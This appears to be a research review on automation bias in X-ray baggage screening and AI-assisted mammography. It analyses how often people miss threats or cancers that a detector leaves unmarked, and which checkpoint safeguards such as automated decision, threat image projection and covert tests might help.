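Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of each image people inspected by recording how much they uncovered before answering. Participants saw the whole bag for a fifth of a second before it turned grey. They then used the mouse to move a small window that showed about 6% of the image at a time, and each part turned grey again when the window moved on.

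The 45 participants were novices who judged 240 greyscale X-ray images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. One group had 10 seconds per image and the other had 5. Donnelly and colleagues say that working screeners often take only about six seconds, so the limits were realistic. Everyone had an automated aid for half of the images. Its result appeared just before the bag as a red or green circle, and then as a frame of the same colour around the whole image with the words "no threat" or "threat item". The aid did not show where in the image a threat was.

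The researchers report results for each combination of aid and time limit only in charts. The first two columns of the table are averages over both time limits, and the last two are averages over images with and without the aid.

| | Without aid | With aid | 10-second limit | 5-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images judged correctly | 88.3% | 86.3% | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Criterion | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
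| Extra area uncovered on harmless images, compared with threat images | 22.0 points | 18.0 points | 22.7 points | 16.8 points |
| Extra time on harmless images, compared with threat images | 2.8 s | 2.3 s | 3.4 s | 1.5 s |

People can stop searching as soon as they find a threat, so they search harmless bags for longer. On average, they uncovered 47% of a harmless image and 27% of an image with a threat. A "no threat" judgment from the aid gives them a reason to stop searching a harmless bag sooner, which should narrow the gap. With the aid, the gap narrowed by four percentage points in area uncovered and by half a second in search time. The aid made no significant difference to area or time on images with a threat, so most of the change probably came from people ending their search of harmless bags earlier.

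The reduction on harmless bags was therefore roughly two to four points, from just under 50%. The aid raised a false alarm on about a quarter of the harmless bags, and people may have searched those as thoroughly as they did without help. If so, the reduction after a "no threat" verdict was about three to five points. One participant uncovered nothing on harmless images when the aid was available.

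If the chance of finding a threat falls in proportion to the area searched, someone who finds 90% of threats alone would find 80–85% when the detector wrongly reports no threat. The actual drop is probably smaller, because people search the least promising parts of a bag last.

Participants had good reason to stop searching much earlier than they did. In each block of 60 images, the aid reported "no threat" 23 times and was right 22 times, so that result lowered the chance of a threat from 50% to about 4%. Yet people still uncovered about nine tenths as much of the image as they did without the aid, so they relied on it only a little.

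The experiment may understate the problem. Rieger and colleagues excluded three people, all with the 5-second limit, who in the second half of the experiment either gave no answers or answered without uncovering anything. Some of them may have given up searching, which is the behaviour in question, though the paper does not report whether they had the aid at the time. Participants also had no other task. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links complacency to situations in which other tasks compete for attention with the automated one. A screener with an explosives detector is in a similar situation, because they have to find guns and knives unaided.

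On the other hand, uncovering an image with a mouse is slower and takes more effort than moving the eyes over it, so participants may have had more reason to stop early than screeners do. The small window also prevented participants from using peripheral vision. Rieger and colleagues do not think this matters much, because objects in the periphery are hard to identify anyway.

### Why the aid made people less accurate

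The aid lowered participants' accuracy by two percentage points because of false alarms. Judging from the published averages, participants reported about 90% of threats with or without the aid, but the share of harmless images they reported as threats rose from about 13% to 17%. The aid gave false alarms on 8 of the 30 harmless images in each block, and participants accepted some of them. They became readier to answer "threat", but their ability to tell threats from harmless bags, measured with a variant of d′, did not change significantly.

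Rieger and colleagues explain that an aid that is right 85% of the time has little to offer people who are right 88% of the time without it. This is only part of the answer, because the aid's sensitivity was 2.59, close to the participants' own. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, participants should have improved if they combined its verdicts efficiently with what they saw. They did not improve, as in the dots and knife experiments.

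The experiment provides almost no evidence on omission errors. The aid missed one threat per block, so each of the 45 participants faced two threats it had missed, for a total of 90 decisions. Rieger and colleagues do not report those decisions separately. With the aid, the average person missed about six of 60 threats, so the aid had correctly announced at least four of those six. Some of those misses may have been late answers, which the researchers counted as "no threat".

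The two misses came on the 56th and 58th images of their blocks, after a long run of correct "no threat" verdicts, which is how omission errors are supposed to develop. But the area participants uncovered on harmless images is more informative than two misses. A person who reads "no threat" cannot know whether the verdict is wrong until they find a threat, so they should search a bag with an unmarked threat much as they would a harmless one until the threat appears in the window.

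The time limit had a larger effect than the aid. People given 5 seconds uncovered 14.7% of the image per second, compared with 11.3% for people given 10 seconds, but this did not make up for the lost time. Their miss rate was about nine percentage points higher and their false alarm rate about four points higher. They did not rely on the aid any more than the 10-second group did. This conflicts with earlier experiments, several by Stephen Rice and colleagues, in which extreme time pressure made people follow an aid more closely and sometimes improved their results. Rieger and colleagues suggest that those experiments imposed harsher limits, and that their own participants were wise not to depend on a mediocre aid.

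Participants also learned where threats tended to be. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the threats lay in the same quarter of the image. Participants found these about a third of a second sooner than threats elsewhere, after uncovering 26% of the image rather than 30%. With 10 seconds to search, they were equally accurate wherever the threat was, but with 5 seconds they found about five percentage points fewer of the threats in unexpected places. People short of time seem to search where they expect a threat and give up on the rest, so screeners are most likely to miss an unmarked threat in an unusual place when there is a queue.

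### When the experimenter sets the viewing time

A shorter search does no harm if the aid helps people take in the image faster. Liechty's viewing-time experiment can test this, because each bag stayed on the screen for one of five fixed times before a jumble of overlapping luggage images replaced it. Each person judged 200 bags unaided, 200 with the location cue (a yellow circle) and 200 with the "stop" or "pass" verdict (a red or green frame). Half the bags contained a knife.

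Sensitivity rises with viewing time and then levels off. Liechty fitted a curve to each person's scores:

d′(t) = A × (1 − e^(−(t − I)/R)), for viewing times t longer than I

Here I is the viewing time a person needs before they do better than guessing, R sets how slowly they improve after that, and A is the performance they would reach with unlimited time. The sum I + R is the processing time, at which a person has reached about 63% of A. An aid that sped up the search would shorten the processing time, and one that helped people judge what they had seen would raise A.

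| | Unaided | Circle around an area | Verdict on the whole bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (d′), aids right 90% of the time | 2.39 | 2.98 | 2.62 |
| Processing time, aids right 60% of the time | 1.49 s | 1.24 s | 1.07 s |

With the more reliable aids, there was fairly good evidence of a higher ceiling for the circle and none for the verdict, but the direct comparison between the two was inconclusive. The data favoured no real difference between the processing times in the second row by more than five to one, because the times varied so much from person to person, even though they look different. The data for the reliable aids also favoured no difference, by about six to one.

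If an aid does not help people take in an image faster, someone who answers "no threat" sooner because of it has gathered less evidence. So the half-second change in the mouse experiment looks like a real reduction in searching. The link is weak, though. Liechty left out five of the 30 people who used the reliable aids and nine of the 30 who used the unreliable ones, because the curve could not be fitted to their data.

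Participants also could not finish sooner by giving up, so the design rules out the behaviour at issue. However, it includes many more unmarked threats than the mouse experiment. An aid that is right 90% of the time would wrongly give "pass" for about ten of each person's 100 knife images. Liechty analysed those images together with the rest, so the results do not show how often people found the knife after a wrong "pass".

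### What eye tracking has shown

Researchers who track eye movements separate failures of guidance, in which a person never looks at the threat, from failures of decision, in which the person looks at it but does not identify it. Donnelly and colleagues list the measures of guidance as the chance that a person looks at the threat, how soon they do so and how many harmless objects they look at. They list the measures of decision as the chance that a person reports the threat after looking at it and how long that takes.

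In 2004, Jason McCarley and colleagues at the University of Illinois tracked people's eyes as they looked for knives in X-ray images of baggage. The images came from the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. With practice, people looked at fewer harmless objects and became much better at identifying a knife once they had looked at it, but they were no more likely to look at it in the first place. Some of the improvement applied only to the particular knives they had practised on. Donnelly and colleagues conclude from this and later work that training improves recognition more than it improves where people look. If screeners look at less of a bag because the detector raised no alarm, better knowledge of threats would do little to make up for it.

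Clutter makes both kinds of failure more common. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiments with overlapping shapes, people more often failed to look at the target or to identify it as the overlap increased. People also took longer to judge transparent objects, like those in an X-ray image, because they had to work out which edges belonged together. A packed bag with a laptop in it therefore gives a screener more chances to miss a bomb in either way, with or without a detector.

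Research on rare threats is the closest parallel to a detector that raises no alarm. When only about 2% of images contain a threat instead of 50%, people look at fewer objects, take longer to look at the threat and are less likely to identify it when they do. A threat is also less likely when a detector raises no alarm, and if screeners respond to this as people respond to rarity, they would search less and recognise fewer of the threats they look at. No one has tested this by tracking screeners' eye movements while they use a detector. Threats are already very rare at checkpoints, so screeners may not notice that the absence of an alarm makes one even less likely.

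Colour is another reason to expect less searching. People who search for two colours at once, as screeners do for explosives and metal, take longer than when they search for one, and they look at many objects of neither colour. A screener who left explosives to the detector could concentrate on metal and search more efficiently for guns and knives, but would skip the orange regions where an unmarked explosive might be. That might help explain why knife detection held up in the simulator study's packed bags, but the study did not record where participants looked.

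Few studies have tracked eye movements during aided baggage search. In Goh's 2005 recordings, students looked longer at the target when a circle marked it, but the recordings are not evidence about threats that the aid left unmarked. A later study of working screeners did not compare marked and unmarked targets. Bielby (2024), in *Researchers find visual inspection experience is essential for airport security screening*, reports that researchers at the Queensland University of Technology tracked the eyes of 39 professionals as they screened passengers' bags at an Australian international airport. According to QUT (2024), the researchers wanted to know how screeners solve problems during X-ray screening and how their strategies change from beginner to expert. They did not set out to measure how a detector affects those strategies.

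CASRA's eye-tracking experiment with gun and knife detectors compares, among other things, how long airport security officers look at threats with and without automatic detection. Its results were still pending in June 2025. CASRA's announcement does not mention whether the detectors missed any of the threats, and only images with missed threats could show whether officers end their search before finding a weapon that the software left unmarked.

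## Which checkpoint safeguards protect against unmarked threats?

Airports have several ways to catch what a screener or a detector misses. Authorities introduced most of them for other problems, such as ignored alarms, fatigue or the rarity of real threats, so this section considers whether each one also helps when a bomb appears on the screen without a frame around it.

### Sending every alarmed bag to a search

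In the experiments described so far, the person at the screen decided whether to believe an alarm, a method called on-screen alarm resolution at checkpoints. The alternative is automated decision, in which every bag that triggers an alarm goes straight to a search. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) compared the two methods and screening without a detector in two experiments with professional screeners at two international airports.

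Experienced screeners found IEDs well without help, and the detector improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job found substantially more of both with a detector. Automated decision led to better detection than on-screen resolution or no detector, but it sent slightly more harmless bags to a search, which the researchers thought airports could accept.

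*Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* (2019), a doctoral thesis by Yanik Sterchi, one of the researchers, gives more detail on what appears to be the same study. When screeners could overrule the alarms, the detector improved IED detection only for inexperienced screeners. Detection of bare explosives rose only when screeners could not overrule the alarms. In the later three-detector experiment, frames on the screen did help screeners detect bare explosives, so the earlier result for bare explosives may apply mainly to the older single-view machines.

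The screeners at the two airports differed both in experience and in how used they were to detectors, so the gap between veterans and newcomers may partly reflect familiarity with the equipment. If it does reflect experience, newcomers may be more likely than veterans to miss an IED that the detector fails to mark, because they gained from frames on IEDs that they often overlooked without them.

The simulator study's percentages can be used to estimate what automated decision would have done in that experiment, assuming that a search finds every bomb and that screeners treat unframed images as they did there.

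| | Trays, on-screen resolution | Trays, automated decision | Bags, on-screen resolution | Bags, automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bombs found | 54% | 85% | 39% | 80% |
| Unmarked bombs found | 40% | 40% | 18% | 18% |
| Harmless images sent to search | 9% | 18% | 4% | 13% |

Automated decision removes about two thirds of the misses, all of them bombs that the detector marked and the screener dismissed. The bombs that still get through are all unmarked. In this example, automated decision also leads to two to four times as many needless searches, a much larger increase than the slight rise that Hättenschwiler and colleagues measured. Sterchi also simulated the flow of bags through a checkpoint and found that throughput fell as the detector's false alarm rate rose, although quick ways of resolving alarms recovered some of the loss.

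Automated decision might change how screeners judge unframed images. In the earlier example of 1,000 bags with 15 test explosives, it takes 210 bags away from the screener, including 13 of the explosives. Explosives then make up 0.25% of the bags left to judge, down from 1.5%, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. But the screener no longer spends time on 197 false alarms, and most of the harm from miscues disappears because the bag is opened anyway. No experiment has measured the net effect.

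Bielby (2024), in *UK invites applicants for security screening alarm resolution project*, describes a British competition for better ways to resolve alarms at checkpoints. For hold baggage, Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018), in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage*, think that a fixed protocol for judging on-screen alarms could improve detection with three-dimensional images. Such a protocol starts from an alarm, so it doesn't help with threats that trigger none.

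### Inserted threats

Threat image projection (TIP) adds stored threats to live images, so screeners see threats whether or not the detector would have found them. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) puts the usual rate at 1–4% of images. Hofer and Schwaninger describe feedback messages that appear when a screener finds an inserted threat, fails to respond to one in time, or reports a threat in a bag that has no inserted one.

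Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose TIP hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they can return to the screen.

Threat image projection (TIP) images are not always realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 TIP images from one European airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, either because the threat was in an impossible place or at an odd angle, or because no attacker would leave it there. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was in a bag. (The paper reports that 58% of the images showed trays, but its overall figures only add up if the share was 42%.) Screeners at that airport found 88% of inserted threats, and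 the researchers expect them to find a smaller share of real ones, which attackers would hide more carefully. Screeners could also learn to recognize unrealistic images instead of real threats.

Riz à Porta and colleagues studied single-view machines and do not discuss whether inserted threats have detector frames. If the software adds the threat image after the detector has analysed the bag, the detector cannot mark it, and the threat will have no frame unless the TIP system draws one. The next table uses the same 1,000 bags, with a detector that has a false alarm rate of 20%, and assumes that all 15 explosives are TIP images.

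| Inserted explosives that get a frame | Frames that are correct | Unframed images with an explosive |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 of 212 (7%) | 0 of 788 |
| 86%, the detector's real hit rate | 13 of 210 (6%) | 2 of 790 (0.25%) |
| None | 0 of 197 | 15 of 803 (1.9%) |

If inserted explosives always had a frame, months of feedback would teach screeners that unframed bags never contain explosives. A screener who looked for explosives only inside frames could score 100% on the inserted ones, and the airport would have no sign that this screener would miss every unmarked bomb. If inserted explosives never had a frame, screeners would learn to search unframed bags, but they would also learn that frames are always wrong, which would be harmful if they resolve alarms on the screen.

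Framing 86% of the inserted explosives would teach screeners the right lesson, but slowly, because each screener would see an unframed one only about once in six sessions. If an airport left half of them unframed instead, a screener would see one in less than two sessions, though about 4% of frames would be correct instead of 6%. Automated decision removes even this small drawback because screeners no longer judge frames, so TIP could use only unmarked threats.

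Scoring individuals on unmarked threats would be harder. Buser found that a screener's TIP score becomes acceptably reliable after around 100 inserted threats. If the same number applies to unmarked explosives and the detector misses 14% of inserted explosives, one screener would need to view about 48,000 bags, or about 600 full 20-minute sessions. Airports could get a reliable score much sooner by pooling results from many screeners.

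### Explaining why the detector fails

Training is the obvious remedy for misplaced trust. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, notes in its *Toolkit on Human Factors and Technology* that equipment influences people's decisions more when it makes part of the decision, as software that draws boxes does. It recommends training screeners, supervisors and managers whenever such equipment is introduced.

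Chavaillaz and colleagues tested a short explanation of the aid's errors in their experiment on plausible and implausible false alarms. All 120 students knew that the aid could be wrong. Half also read that the software may mistake a harmless object for a threat because the two look alike. The explanation had no significant effect on detection, compliance, reliance or trust, but it slowed people down. Students who read it took 1.59 seconds to report a threat, compared with 1.37 seconds for those who didn't, and with the less reliable aid they spent about a second longer on harmless images.

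That is weak evidence about omission errors, because the explanation covered false alarms but not misses. The experiment could have given much better evidence if the researchers had reported decisions about unmarked threats separately. The aid was right on 91% of images for half of the students and on 72% for the rest, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, so it must have missed 12 of the 128 threats for the first group and 36 for the second. Together the students made nearly 2,900 decisions about unmarked threats, compared with 256 in the simulator study.

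The full results also show that false alarms did more harm when they marked plausible objects, a point the paper's summary leaves unclear. Students whose aid marked plausible objects had a d′ of 2.14, compared with 2.57 for those whose aid marked implausible ones. They also complied with more alarms (79% against 70%). The published averages imply that they reported about 90% of threats and a fifth of harmless images, while the other students reported 87% and 7%. Plausible false alarms therefore led to more needless searches but not to more missed threats.

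It is unclear whether explaining the detector's misses to screeners would do better. In the simulator study, the researchers told screeners the detector's hit rate, which implied that it missed one bomb in four, but the screeners still cleared most of the unmarked bombs. The wording may also have an unexpected effect. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Frank Lacson and others in which people relied less on an aid after hearing that it was right about 80% of the time than after hearing that it failed 20% of the time. Neither description improved performance. The students in the 2020 experiment already underestimated their aid's accuracy, by 20 percentage points for the better aid.

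Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest longer, interactive training with examples and feedback. For explosives, useful examples would be images of bombs that the detector failed to mark, since screeners do not learn what such a bomb looks like from a general warning.

### Asking screeners to reject more bags

Screeners can find more unmarked threats by sending more doubtful bags to be searched, even if they get no better at seeing the threats. Sterchi found that screeners could detect more threats of unfamiliar kinds by becoming readier to answer "threat". Those who were good at recognising everyday objects gained more, presumably because they could rule out harmless items and treat only the rest as suspicious.

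In the simulator study, screeners who saw electronics in bags reported 18% of unmarked bombs and 3% of harmless unframed images. If they had accepted a false alarm rate of 10% on unframed images, they would have found an estimated 29% to 38% of the unmarked bombs. The higher figure assumes that suspicion varies as much for threats as for harmless images, and the lower one uses the unequal variation that Sterchi found to fit X-ray inspection best.

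That would mean seven more searches per 100 unframed bags, on top of the searches of alarmed bags. A busy airport might not have the capacity to do this for every bag, but it could apply the stricter standard only to bags with electronics, where screeners in the simulator study missed the most threats.

### Limits on continuous screening

The 20-minute limit in Europe comes from a 2015 Commission regulation and was in force when Buser wrote in 2023. Screeners may do another job at the checkpoint instead of taking the ten-minute break. The limit is probably based on laboratory research into vigilance (watching for rare signals over long periods) rather than on studies of baggage screening.

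Buser and colleagues had one group of screeners inspect images for an hour without a break while another group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Both groups maintained their ability to tell threats from harmless bags, and breaks didn't affect it. Screeners' readiness to answer "threat" did change over time, and those without breaks reported more distress.

The researchers then spent four months following screeners at a European airport, who worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint for up to 60 minutes at a time. Hit rates fell with time only when screeners had many images to check per minute. Screeners also became faster and rejected fewer bags as a session went on. Buser suggests airports could consider sessions of 30–40 minutes.

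*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) compared screening in remote rooms with screening at ordinary checkpoint lanes. According to CASRA's *News & Newsletter*, screeners in remote rooms found more prohibited items but took longer. Detection declined with time at the screen in both settings, and more steeply when the workload was high.

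For unmarked threats, the main concern is a change in how readily screeners reject bags. Under automated decision, a tired screener cannot let an alarmed bag through, so any growing reluctance to reject bags affects only those without an alarm. A time limit on sessions may contain that reluctance, but it does not stop a screener from trusting the absence of a frame in the first minute. To learn how much a limit helps, researchers would have to score framed and unframed threats separately as a session goes on.

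### Covert tests

In a covert test, the threat is physically in the bag, so the detector analyses it and either frames it or misses it. Covert tests are therefore a more complete check than TIP, where the threat is only an image. Buser compared TIP scores with covert test results at a European airport and concluded that TIP can be a valid measure of how well screeners find real threats.

To check whether screeners find unmarked threats, covert testers would need to include materials or shapes that the detector is known to miss, and record whether a frame appeared. If the detector reliably frames the test bomb, the test measures whether the screener accepts an alarm, and under automated decision it does not test the screener at all.

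Even then, a failed test has no unaided baseline, so it cannot show that the detector caused the miss. TIP is better suited to that question because it can show the same threat many times. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, the average stored threat appeared about 376 times in a year. Suppose an airport framed a given bomb on a random half of its appearances. If screeners usually found it 88% of the time, a year's data would measure the frame's effect on detection of that bomb to within about seven percentage points either way. Showing the same bomb on lanes without a detector would supply the unaided baseline. The difference in detection rate between those lanes and the unframed appearances would measure omission errors among working screeners.

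## What happens when AI leaves a lesion unmarked for a radiologist?

Radiology researchers have given readers the same images with and without marking software, which is close to the comparison that airports still need. In the most direct recent study, experienced readers found 71% of a group of breast cancers when they worked alone, but 39% of the same cancers when they worked with an AI that had missed them. However, a large trial found that a breast screening programme using AI detected more cancers overall.

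Most of this work uses mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The person reading the mammogram decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Radiologists use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate, which is the share of cancers they recall, and not d′. Their "specificity" is 100% minus the false alarm rate.

### Unmarked cancers in the older software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs began marking suspicious areas on mammograms long before current AI. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without one such program, R2 ImageChecker, and on average its marks neither helped nor harmed them. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers did when the program missed a cancer. The trial contained only about 16 such cancers, so they assembled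 a new set of 60 cases. Thirty had cancer, and the program had missed 20 of those.

Twenty of the trial's readers judged the new set with the program's marks. They recalled so few cancers that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without marks. The table shows the share of cases each group recalled.

| | With marks (20 readers) | Without marks (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
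| Cancer, correctly marked (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only elsewhere (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks (12 cases) | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy, no marks (18 cases) | 6% | 12% |

Six of the 30 cancers were probably undetectable. The researchers judged this after six senior readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were. Without those six cancers, readers with the program recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%. That gap is still large, but it is based on only five cancers.

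The readers with marks also recalled fewer cases of every other kind, including correctly marked cancers. On the normal-curve scale used for d′, their recall rates were 0.7 lower for unmarked cancers and 0.3 to 0.4 lower for each of the other four rows. A general reluctance to recall that lowered every rate by 0.3 to 0.4 would have reduced recall of all nine unmarked cancers from 46% to about 33%, leaving only about 12 of the 25 points due specifically to the missing marks. The program may also have caused the rest, or the two groups may have differed, since the researchers could not assign readers at random.

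Readers also did not notice how much worse the program had become. In the trial's sets, only one or two of every seven to 13 unmarked cases had cancer, compared with nine of 27 in the new set. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

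Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched less carefully, or may have seen something suspicious and deferred to the program. Both explanations also apply to screeners. According to AuntMinnieEurope, a later analysis of the British trial found that an average effect of zero had hidden both good and bad effects of the marks, which varied with the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case.

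### When cancers are rare

Half the cases in that experiment had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in British screening. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, could make cancers rare because they tested members of the public, 24 in each experiment. They pasted masses into healthy mammograms and drew red boxes to stand for the software's marks. The box was around the mass for 60% of masses and elsewhere for 20%, and the other 20% had no box. Other groups searched without any boxes. The table shows the share of cancers people missed when 2% of images contained one.

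| | One familiar mass | Eight different masses |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 10% | 20% |
| Box on the cancer | 6% | 3% |
| Box elsewhere | 15% | 24% |
| Software on, no box | 26% | 16% |

When cancers were rare and people were looking for one familiar mass, those using the software missed significantly more of the cancers it left unmarked than people without software did. When half the images contained the mass, the miss rates were only 1.7% with the software and 0.7% without it. An unmarked cancer was therefore much more likely to be missed when cancers were rare.

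For rare cancers, the second column does not support Kunar and colleagues' conclusion that a missing box was worse than having no software. People looking for eight kinds of mass missed 16% of the unmarked cancers, while the group without software missed 20%. They missed fewer because they were more willing to report a mass, which they did in 32% of the healthy images that had no box, compared with 13% for the group without software. That willingness hid any loss in their ability to tell cancers from healthy images.

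### Cancers that current AI misses

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest current evidence, because the same people judged the same cases with and without AI. Ten readers from the British national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms alone while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same mammograms with Lunit, a commercial AI that outlines suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. The researchers chose cases on which the AI often failed. Lunit had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something in 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

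The median reader recalled 71% (ten) of the 14 cancers the AI missed when reading alone and 39% (five or six) when reading with the AI. About half of the reader's misses with the AI would therefore have happened without it.

Readers recalled 79% of the falsely marked healthy cases when working alone and 61% with the AI. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked something for recall in a healthy woman's images when they worked alone, but only two did so after the AI had marked three places with scores of 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have reassured them, even though the AI had marked the images.

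The fall in recall of healthy women complicates the main result, because it means readers had become more reluctant to recall people in general. If their reluctance had grown equally for the missed cancers, recall of those would have fallen from 71% to about 51%. The remaining 12 points of the 32-point fall would be specific to cancers that the AI missed, which matches the estimate for the older program. But if the AI's low scores caused the general reluctance, the AI caused the whole fall.

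Everyone read the cases alone first, so the study cannot separate the AI's effect from anything else that changed over the six weeks. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the researchers also acknowledge that they used one company's software and that the readers had little experience working with AI. Readers who had used AI for years might trust it more, or might have learned which cancers it tends to miss.

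### Where radiologists look

When readers judged cancers the AI had missed, they fixated (rested their eyes on a spot) 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. The researchers interpret this as reduced search effort. But the rate fell by only about 6%, while the share of these cancers that readers recalled fell by almost half. The fixation rate also does not show whether a reader looked at the cancer. Many readers may have looked at it and dismissed it, which is the second of Alberdi's explanations.

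A larger eye-tracking study found a clearer change in search. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, was published in July 2025. In the study, 12 breast radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both alone and with AI. With the AI, they looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the area around a cancer. Their accuracy across all possible recall thresholds rose from 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. They recalled 87.2% of the cancers with the AI and 81.7% without it, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

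The researchers call this a more efficient search, which is fair when the AI marks the right place. But a radiologist who looks less at the breast outside the marks is less likely to find a cancer there, and the overall averages do not show how often that happened. There may have been few cancers outside the marks to miss. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, who observed that the AI could have flagged every cancer in the set while clearing half of the healthy cases. Wolfe also noted that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it.

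AI marks do not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested three radiologists on 180 chest X-rays, of which 120 showed a lump in the lung. The researchers drew boxes that correctly marked 80% of the lumps and led the radiologists to believe an AI had placed them. With boxes, the radiologists took about five seconds longer and looked at more of the lungs. The researchers analysed eye movements only for correctly marked lumps, so it is unclear whether the radiologists also searched more widely when a lump had no box.

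### Does experience help?

The chest X-ray study included a radiologist with 11 years' experience, one with five years and one with a year. They read the images with boxes first, and without them at least two weeks later. The counts below are converted from the published percentages and give the result without boxes, then with them.

| | 11 years | 5 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked lumps found (of 96) | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
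| Lumps found that the boxes missed (of 24) | 14 → 17 | 16 → 2 | 11 → 13 |
| All lumps found (of 120) | 81 → 97 | 95 → 97 | 72 → 95 |
| Healthy images reported (of 60) | 3 → 14 | 22 → 11 | 2 → 8 |

Only the radiologist with five years' experience missed more of the unmarked lumps with the boxes than without them. That radiologist was also by far the fastest and followed the boxes on almost every image. The other two found slightly more of the unmarked lumps when they had the boxes, but they also reported lumps in many more healthy images, so they had become more willing to report a lump anywhere. The three radiologists differed widely, but three people are too few to show an effect of experience.

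Larger studies suggest that experience protects people from wrong advice, though not completely. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms were after seeing a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, readers at each experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced readers 25% and very experienced readers 46%. The experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, and a wrong category, unlike a missing mark, is active advice.

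In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless artery, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as normal, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal with and without the AI. Accepting a false mark is a commission error, which very experienced readers seem to resist well. The experienced mammogram readers in Taib's study also dismissed false marks but still missed many of the unmarked cancers.

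Some evidence is more encouraging. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, there were 86 occasions when at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right on 76 of them, including 52 where the AI had missed something. But this count leaves out every occasion when most of the radiologists went along with the AI's miss, so it doesn't show how often that happened.

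Forming an opinion before seeing the marks may also help. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched each mammogram before seeing the software's marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start, although they missed more of the correctly marked cancers (11% instead of 6%). The readers in Alberdi's study were told to look at the films before the program's output, but this did not prevent the misses. An instruction may be less effective than a display that hides the marks until the reader has answered.

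### How a programme can find more cancers and miss more unmarked ones

Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, points out that Taib's results appeared a week before a study in the same journal in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. The two results are compatible because most cancers are ones that the AI marks. If the AI marks a share s of cancers, and readers gain G points on those and lose L points on the rest, then:

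change in overall hit rate = s × G − (1 − s) × L

In one real case, the boxes marked 80% of the lumps, and the hit rate of the radiologist with five years' experience rose by 17 points on those lumps but fell by 58 points on the other 20%. The overall hit rate still rose by about two points (0.8 × 17 − 0.2 × 58), so the drop on unmarked lumps would not have been visible from the total alone.

The next table shows how much readers must gain on marked cancers to break even if they lose 32 points on unmarked ones, as in Taib's study.

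| Share of cancers the AI marks | Cancers lost per 100 because of missing marks | Gain needed on marked cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 11 | 17 points |
| 80% | 6 | 8 points |
| 90% | 3 | 4 points |
| 95% | 2 | 2 points |

The 65% row corresponds to Taib's test set, which the researchers deliberately filled with the AI's mistakes. An AI that marks 90% or more of cancers needs to help radiologists only a little on those to make up for the harm on the cancers it leaves unmarked.

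The best evidence on a whole screening programme comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, the software decided whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram and marked suspicious areas. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%. An earlier report from the trial found that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

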